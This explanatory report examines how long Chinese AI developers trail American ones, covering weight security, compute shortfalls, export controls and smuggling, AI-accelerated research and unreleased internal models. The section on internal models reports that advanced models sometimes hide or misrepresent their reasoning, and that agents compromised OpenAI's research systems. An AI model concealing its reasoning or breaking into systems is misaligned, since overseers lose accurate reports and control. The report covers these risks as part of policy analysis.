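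Outsiders don't know which level each developer has reached. The companies do not disclose it, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, and the speaker offers only a personal estimate. RAND's 2026 report, which applies the same five levels to methods, says most frontier developers may already have many of the measures for levels 1 and 2, and could probably start on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 could take years of preparation and help from the government. Work on level 5 is at an early stage, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first version of a standard for data centres that could meet it. If the leading companies are at level 3 or below, a capable state could probably steal from them.

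Weights are easier to protect than methods because a company can keep them on a few guarded servers, while methods are also in documents, messages and employees' heads. The 2024 report identified 38 ways to attack a developer, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The 2026 report added six that apply to methods, mainly because people can pass on an idea by talking. RAND accepts that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods.

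The main way to protect methods is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of it. This also slows research, because colleagues learn less from one another. If strict secrecy made an American company 10 percent slower, the company would lose a little over a month of progress in a year, or 20 to 30 percent of a lead of four to six months. Secrecy would preserve the lead only if the leaks it prevented would have saved Chinese developers more time than the company lost.

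### Undetected theft and the question of stolen weights

Court cases probably reveal only part of the theft. Ding started taking files from Google in May 2022 and still worked there in December 2023, when he copied them to his own computer. Someone who describes a method to a friend leaves no files to find. The 20 experts RAND consulted in 2025 considered human sources, including employees who give away secrets by accident, the most serious threat. Prosecutors also choose cases they can prove, and recently they have been busiest with chip smuggling, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

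There appears to be no publicly established case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The known cases concern trade secrets such as Google's chip designs, and RAND's work describes only what attackers could do. But an intelligence service that had stolen weights would want to hide it, and the victim might not know.

The speed of China's catch-up is not good evidence of such a theft either, because distillation, published methods and China's own researchers can explain much of it. A model built on stolen weights should also be about as strong as the original in almost every subject. Kimi K3 came near the top in front-end coding but far behind in hacking, which looks more like the result of a developer's own training choices. And a company that released a stolen model with open weights would let the victim compare those weights with its own.

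These arguments apply only to models that Chinese companies release, not to a stolen model that a government uses in secret, which would not appear in any public ranking.

Stealing model weights would become more attractive if American companies kept their strongest models for internal use. Chinese developers could not distil a model that nobody sells, and would have no published weights to download, so a stolen copy could give them abilities they had no legal way to study.

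## Computing power as the limit on catching up

A company that is behind can copy a method, hire its inventor or even steal a finished model, but it needs chips to benefit from any of these. Chips are also harder to share than knowledge, because a chip that is busy with one company's work can't do another's, while any number of companies can use the same published method at once.

Developers need compute for experiments, final training runs and serving customers. Experiments take the largest share. A company with a tenth of a rival's chips can run a tenth as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at a tenth of the size. Smaller experiments are a less reliable guide to large models.

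The computation needed for a final training run is proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a tenth of the computing power must make that product ten times smaller to finish in the same time. If it cuts both equally, its model will have about a third as many active parameters and train on about a third as much text. It could instead train for ten times as long, but a three-month run would then take two and a half years.

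AI companies must divide their chips between serving customers and research. If a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for customers, it has 60 left for research. If a follower has 10 units and needs 6 for customers, it has 4 left, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a fifteenfold gap in research compute. Moonshot reached its compute limit in July 2026, when it had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3.

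### The size of the shortfall

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more.

Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team also described a large shortage in January 2026, although China's large technology companies have more money than start-ups such as MiniMax and Z.ai. He estimated that American compute was ten to 100 times greater. Estimates for individual models fall near the lower end of that range. OpenAI's o1 took about ten times as much computation as DeepSeek's R1, and GPT-5 took about 18 times as much as V3.1, though the figures for both American models are speculative.

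These figures measure different things. Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power because a company that buys smuggled chips may pay much more for each one. Figures for final training runs exclude the computation used for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch would prefer to compare total compute budgets but lacks the data for most companies.

### Whether efficiency can make up a tenfold shortfall

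A developer with fewer chips can compensate by getting more from each one. Epoch judges these efficiency gains by whether they help the follower more than the leader.

The table applies this test to a leader with 100 units of compute and a follower with 10. Effective compute is the number of units multiplied by the savings each side can use, so a threefold saving makes each unit do the work of three.

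| Savings | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| Threefold, follower only | 100 | 30 | 3.3 times |
| Twofold, both sides | 200 | 20 | 10 times |
| Both of the above | 200 | 60 | 3.3 times |
| Threefold for the leader, twofold for the follower | 300 | 20 | 15 times |

The twofold saving lets the follower build a better model, so it reaches the old frontier sooner. But it doesn't reduce the leader's advantage, because the leader gets the same saving. In the last row, a new method doubles the follower's effective compute but still leaves the follower further behind. This can happen with methods that save more in larger training runs, as the transformer does.

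Epoch considers three ways a follower might become more efficient: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs, known as distillation. Distillation may cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold. It comes closest to the second row of the table, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Copying methods is closer to the third row, because leaders also copy followers.

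A shortage of chips could plausibly make followers more inventive. A company with few chips has to look for ways to save compute, and it can risk an unusual design because a failed small run costs less than a failed large one. DeepSeek's compressed attention fits this argument. Epoch still expects the richer companies to innovate at least as fast, because they can test more ideas and pay researchers more. It points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This record suggests that compute helps innovation, but those companies also had some of the world's best researchers, so it is unclear how much of their success came from compute.

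Epoch concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, though it says another breakthrough as large as reasoning could change this. A follower can combine savings, but even with a threefold saving from distillation, it would need a further saving of more than threefold that the leader couldn't also use.

### Why the lag has stayed roughly steady

If compute matters so much, a country with a tenth as much might be expected to fall further behind every year. It need not, because the lag depends on how quickly the leader's effective compute grows as well as on the size of its advantage. Let R be the leader's advantage in effective compute, and g the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. If ability depends on effective compute alone, the lag in months is

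12 × log R / log g

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods halved the compute needed about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or cut it by a factor of 2.8 a year. If the leader's supply of compute also grows 3.5-fold a year, its effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a tenfold advantage equals a 12-month lead. If distillation reduces the advantage to 3.3-fold, the lag is about six months.

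That is close to the four to six months that the best recent measurements support, but the growth rate is only an assumption. The calculation still shows that a large shortage of compute is compatible with a short lag. The lag can also hold steady, because R stays constant if both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate.

Epoch similarly guesses that the capability gap between American and Chinese developers has changed little because the overall gap in their compute has changed little. But the gap in training compute has grown somewhat, and the models trained with the most compute were not always the best. Epoch suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro used their compute inefficiently. The arrival of reasoning models during the same period also complicates the comparison.

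The leader also uses part of its larger budget for the failed experiments that precede a new method and for serving many more customers. A follower does not have to match either to reproduce one particular model, so a tenfold difference in total budgets can overstate its disadvantage.

The follower would fall further behind if its supply of chips stopped growing. In the example above, if both sides kept gaining equally from better methods but only the leader got more chips, the leader's advantage would rise after a year from 3.3 times to nearly 12 times. The lag would grow from about six months to almost 13.

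In April 2026, Epoch thought the compute gap could widen in the near term. American companies were building data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic production held China back. Epoch thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. By July, Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap on Epoch's index from about eight points to five. That change is small compared with the margins of error, and not all the new data centres were in use yet, so the forecast may still prove right.

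### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia's H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, stayed within those limits until a stricter BIS rule took effect on 17 November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Nvidia then made the H20, which does far fewer calculations per second than an H100 but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models for customers than to training them.

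Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota for a typical country at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. In April, the Trump administration required licences for the H20, which stopped sales. It announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in July it agreed to let H20 sales resume.

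In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, case by case. Under the conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users headquartered in China or several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

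Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* relays an analysis by CNAS, the Washington think tank, which judged that 850,000 exported H200s could train models as good as the American frontier at the time, or better. The policy might permit that many exports if suppliers used the whole allowance, but the figure is not evidence of how many chips China received.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies could stockpile chips before each new restriction took effect, but they couldn't add to the stockpile afterward, and those chips lost value as rivals bought faster ones.

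Restricted chips also reach China through smuggling, which has no set end date. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips.

Most of the data behind this estimate is private, and SemiAnalysis sells such data to clients. But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also supports the estimate with public trade statistics. The value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. China classifies imports by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies exports by their next destination, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

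The mismatch alone does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that China can buy legally. The prices are better evidence. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits AI servers and is far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips.

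Individual cases are harder to establish. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips a server, the deal would have covered only 256 chips, enough to serve some customers or run experiments but not to train a frontier model.

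Renting chips abroad was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In June 2026, BIS stressed that suppliers also needed a licence to provide advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips from a Malaysian company, but a supplier needed a licence to sell it chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

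Renting chips through overseas clouds was already getting harder before the government closed much of that route. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* on 9 November that Nvidia had imposed on its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

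### Chinese-made chips

China's other option is to make its own chips. CNAS figures cited by Introl put the combined output of Chinese factories in 2026 at the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s, including the Ascend chips made for Huawei, Nvidia's best-known Chinese rival.

The exports that CNAS considered would therefore have added more than twice as many chips as China could make itself, roughly tripling its supply for the year. If SemiAnalysis is right about smuggling, the restricted chips already in China equal well over a year of domestic production. Counting in equivalents also somewhat overstates the usefulness of domestic chips, because a developer needs more of the weaker chips for the same job and has to connect them and adapt its software to them.

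### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

BIS announced a new rule in mid-November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. Its stated aim is to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

The rule controls the supply of chips to data centres. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or several other countries under US arms embargoes. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, whoever the final user is, with an exception for American companies.

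"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The News International puts the limit at 750 Nvidia H100s. Perkins Coie's conversion for the earlier quotas, in which 790 million TPP is roughly 50,000 high-end chips, gives a similar figure of about 760. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. A company can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds together the TPP of data centres that share their work over a network.

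DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, so a cluster of 750 comparable chips, just below the limit, could train it in about five months. By Epoch's speculative estimate, GPT-5 took 20 times as much computation as V3, which would take the same cluster more than eight years. The rule therefore still allows companies to run experiments, train small models and serve some customers, and mainly restricts large training runs.

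Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Sellers of Nvidia chips told some cloud companies they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed in Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

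In the week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot became one of the first to cancel, giving up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A B300, one of the Blackwell chips, rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to The Business Times. At that price, $150 million would buy about 19 million chip-hours, or roughly 2,200 chips for a year. That is about seven times the chip-hours DeepSeek used for V3, on much faster chips.

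Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects to need at least a year between models if it can no longer use chips abroad, people familiar with the company told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times. This could considerably increase its lag even if each model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose each model is four months behind at release. With a release every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With a release every year, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. China's lag would grow less than Moonshot's if another Chinese developer released a strong model in between.

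Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete loss of access, which has not happened yet. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the limit could change. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep serving customers from other countries. This would make sense because a company can serve customers from many small clusters but needs one large, closely connected cluster for pretraining.

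### Whether controls preserve the lead

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is the one input China can't easily copy. Chinese developers' own accounts give this argument some support. MiniMax and DeepSeek have both blamed weaknesses in their models on a shortage of compute. The new rule may also have contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, although distillation safeguards were already slowing that model. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Tencent also expects its next Hunyuan model to be delayed.

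Opponents reply that a Chinese company with no access to Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or design its own chips. Its money then pays for Chinese research and factories, and its engineers improve the software for Chinese chips. There are early signs of this. The South Korean newspaper Financial News reported in November that Chinese AI companies planned to focus on chips developed in China after losing their supply from Nvidia, and Radar Digital reports that Alibaba is using more of its own chips.

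Plans to buy Chinese chips are weak evidence that Chinese factories will make more of them. If the factories already sell everything they can produce, more demand raises prices first and raises output only after companies build new production lines. Export controls on chipmaking equipment slow that construction. Beijing had been paying to build up the industry since at least 2014, when it set up a national chip investment fund, so some of the growth since 2022 would have happened without the controls.

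The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, by narrowing the ways a factory can show that a chip from a designer without US approval is not a restricted AI chip. Radar Digital reports that TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, which make chips for other companies, suspended some supplies to China afterwards. In the short run this reduces the number of Chinese-designed chips, but it also gives their designers a strong reason to invest in factories in China.

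Both sides could therefore be right about different periods. To replace the 850,000 chips in CNAS's example, China would have to raise its output from 390,000 to 1.24 million H200 equivalents a year. Even if production doubled every year, that would take about 20 months, and American companies would be buying more and better chips in the meantime. Epoch expects the shortage to last two or three years but thinks Chinese chip production becomes more likely to recover as time goes on.

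On that timetable, the controls would give American developers a few years with more compute, at the risk of a stronger Chinese chip industry afterwards. That may be a bad trade if leads in AI don't last. It looks much better to anyone who expects the country that is ahead during those years to stay ahead.

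## How a lead of months could become permanent

The idea that whoever is ahead in AI at the right moment could stay ahead predates today's language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to achieve complete world domination.

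Bostrom thought the outcome depended mostly on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. He defined the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving the system divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Once the system can do much of the work itself, each improvement adds to the effort, and progress speeds up unless further improvements become harder just as quickly. Rivals could copy each step if this transition took decades, but if it took days or weeks, the leader could finish before a rival six months behind had started. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the transition took months or years.

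Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. A company could then run the equivalent of 100 million researchers and fit a decade of progress in methods into a year or less. During such a year, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Aschenbrenner compared the military effect of a lead of a year or more to the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces with much newer weapons defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war.

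Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released R1. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, which he called a "unipolar" world. He said it was unclear whether that would last, but that AI able to build smarter AI might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

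Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, is more confident. It describes two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and disrupts distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with the lead still growing. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models stay a few months behind. China might then gain more from AI than the United States does, because Beijing gets its slightly weaker models into industry and the armed forces faster, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI abroad.

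Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. It still argues that more compute produces better methods, which in turn produce "a durable lead in AI itself". This is a more modest claim than Bostrom's, and it comes from a company that competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, objects that Anthropic simply assumes the decisive period will fall within the next two years. Amodei had put it in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now puts it in 2028. A delay of a year or two doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it matters because export controls could lose their effect before the decisive period begins.

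### A simple model of the gap

A lead grows or shrinks depending on how fast each side improves by itself and how much the follower learns from the leader. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, combines these. The leader improves at a rate of g ECI points a year. The follower improves by f points a year through its own work, plus s times the gap, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. If G is the gap, it changes at the rate

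dG/dt = g − f − sG

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so the steady gap is (g − f)/s. Dividing by g gives the steady lag in years, (1 − f/g)/s.

The table starts with g = 14, an estimate based on the frontier's recent pace. It assumes f = 7 and s = 0.75, so each point of gap adds 0.75 points a year to the follower's pace. The values of f and s are guesses, chosen to give the eight-month lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

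| Case | g | f | s | Steady gap (points) | Steady lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 7 | 0.75 | 9.3 | 8 |
| Leader twice as fast | 28 | 7 | 0.75 | 28 | 12 |
| Both twice as fast | 28 | 14 | 0.75 | 18.7 | 8 |
| Follower learns half as much from leader | 14 | 7 | 0.375 | 18.7 | 16 |
| Follower's own progress stops | 14 | 0 | 0.75 | 18.7 | 16 |

Doubling the leader's speed triples the gap but lengthens the lag by only half. If both sides double their speed, the gap doubles but the lag doesn't change. A gap of 28 points is large. For comparison, only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

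In this model, the lag can't exceed 1/s years, however fast the leader becomes. When s is 0.75, that limit is 16 months. The gap in ability has no limit, so a follower could stay about a year behind indefinitely while the gap kept growing. The gap matters more than the lag for a decisive strategic advantage, because being a year behind is tolerable if a year of progress produces a better coding assistant but could be disastrous if it produces several new kinds of weapon.

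The lag would also be a late sign of a widening gap. If g doubled today, the gap would rise from 9.3 points to about 19 within a year, while the measured lag would dip to about seven months and then return to about eight. The lag would dip because the follower would speed up in response to the wider gap while still passing levels that the leader had reached at its old, slower pace.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a follower can always learn more from a bigger gap. A chip shortage might cap the follower's total pace. If that cap were 20 points a year and the leader moved at 28, the gap would eventually grow by eight points a year and the lag by more than three months a year, indefinitely. A fast leader therefore makes the lag grow forever only if the follower hits such a limit or stops learning from the leader.

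### AI that speeds up AI research

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both expected AI to take over the work of improving AI, which would raise g. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined whether better software alone could sustain this acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

The answer depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

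At r = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. At r = 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer than the one before. At r = 1.2, each takes about 11 percent less time, so if the first took eight months, the tenth would take less than three.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central estimate of 1.2 for r but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. They thought full automation had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Because their range for r extends well below 1, it is consistent with progress that slows down as well as progress that accelerates.

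Full automation is also a hard condition to meet. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work instantly.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own researchers' use of AI agents. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Such use was growing very quickly, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

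Agent time measures effort rather than results. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October agents were completing, without help, 46 percent of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75 percent of complex tasks in writing code for inference.

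OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and to limit progress. It also says compute may become a more important constraint. An agent can propose an experiment in minutes, but running the experiment still takes chips, so automated researchers are more useful to a company with many chips than to one with few. This is the core of Anthropic's argument that compute compounds.

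METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for an effect on the models themselves. A small team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. The team concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

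METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) stresses that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop the acceleration. That fits an r above 1, though one year is too short to estimate r well.

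Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. The company said in its IPO filing that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026) thinks it already has, and writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that assessment.

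There are several reasons to doubt the doubling. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Epoch AI's scores show even less acceleration. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the best public American models improved at close to their earlier pace of 14 points a year. Anthropic may have sped up partly by catching up with its American rivals, or most of the acceleration may be in models released since July or not yet released.

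A larger model could also explain part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter reads METR's graph as showing growth of 29 points a year, close to the doubled rate in the table. But the commenter finds the data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change when reasoning models arrived. On three measures of ability, these models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration. The change coincided with new training methods and heavier use of compute, so faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research.

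Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in a real research group. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared popular forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Still, a company could double its speed by having agents take over many of its researchers' short tasks, even if the agents couldn't work alone for months.

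Even a real doubling at Anthropic would widen the lead over China only if Chinese developers, who also use AI to write code and run experiments, did not speed up too. A follower five months behind has AI research assistants about as good as the leader's were five months ago, so f also rises, after a delay. In Anthropic's less favourable scenario, Chinese developers use American models for their research. Epoch's measure of the gap between the two countries' public models also narrowed between December 2025 and July 2026, when it should have widened if the leader were pulling away.

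### Models that stay inside the company

Public models may not show how far ahead the leaders are. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources on internal debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a "research" version of Claude, to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years.

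The sources gave no benchmark scores, so outsiders can't convert "far more powerful" into a number of months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but American companies probably wait longer to release finished models, so counting unreleased models would lengthen the lag.

The companies are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for their own use. In the simple model, doing so would lower s, because Chinese developers could no longer distil the best models. Secrecy about methods also lowers s. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

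The nine-month lag that DeepSeek's researchers feared without distillation gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the lag grows from five months to nine and f is half of g, s falls from 1.2 to about 0.67, so the follower would learn a little over half as much from each point of gap as before. The follower would still have published methods, its own open-weight models and researchers who change jobs.

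A leader that keeps its model internal also gives up the income from selling it, which it needs for chips. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies offer products for science, mathematics or business without opening the model to everyone. Such products would still reveal some of what the model can do. Every rival learned from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a language model could reach that level, much as DeepSeek learned from o1-preview that reasoning models worked.

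A more serious difficulty is that the companies are holding these models back because they are hard to control. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. A company that lets such a model do its research risks flawed results, sabotaged experiments or a break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

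This has already slowed some work. After agents compromised OpenAI's research systems in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted its Astra models further because early evidence suggested they might have critical hacking abilities. In the training runs OpenAI analysed, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so the restrictions slowed work on OpenAI's strongest models much more than its research as a whole.

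Some insiders want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, g would fall. In the simple model, halving g from 14 to 7 would eventually close the gap, because the follower would match the leader's pace through its own work alone.

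### Revenue that buys more compute

A better model attracts more customers, and the company can spend the revenue on chips to train an even better one. Anthropic says a "colossal capital advantage" from revenue and investment is one of America's main strengths, and that Chinese developers have neither the chips nor the money to compete. If the leader's income grows faster than the follower's, this cycle widens the gap in compute every year.

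Falling costs make a lead harder to keep. In Amodei's invented example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent, so the leader has to spend ten times as much for each additional 20 percentage points. Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods cut the cost of any given level of ability about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in a year and about $6 million in two.

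A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could then afford the leader's current model after about 20 months, provided it had access to the better methods. This holds even if its budget never grew and it learned nothing by distillation. On these assumptions, a tenfold advantage in money produces a long but not permanent lag. The lag would keep growing only if the leader kept multiplying its advantage.

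Competition also limits what the leader can earn, because the leader can charge much more than cheaper Chinese models only for work those models do noticeably worse. Followers also have other sources of money. Alibaba can fund research from its shopping and cloud businesses, and Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

The cycle could speed up if the leading company began to make large amounts of money from AI without selling access to it, for example by using it to design medicines itself. The company could then keep its best model secret and still pay for more chips.

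### Using the lead to block the rival

A leader can also try to slow the follower. Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese use of overseas data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and make distillation attacks clearly illegal. It cites an estimate that the chips Huawei produces will have 4 percent of the total computing power of those Nvidia produces in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with stricter controls, the US would have access to about 11 times as much compute as China.

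In the simple model, fewer chips lower f, and less distillation lowers s. Stopping the follower's own progress (f = 0) would lengthen the lag from eight months to 16. Halving both f and s would lengthen it to 24 months, the upper end of Anthropic's favourable scenario, with a gap of 28 points. The policies would therefore have to be very effective at lowering both f and s to produce the lead Anthropic hopes for.

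Such a lead would last only while the policies did. Controls depend on Congress, the White House and the governments of countries that make chips and chipmaking tools, and American policy on chip sales to China has already changed direction several times. Anthropic expects success to strengthen the coalition, because a large lead would attract allies, customers and scientists. But it would also give other countries reason to worry about depending on one supplier, and some might therefore buy Chinese AI.

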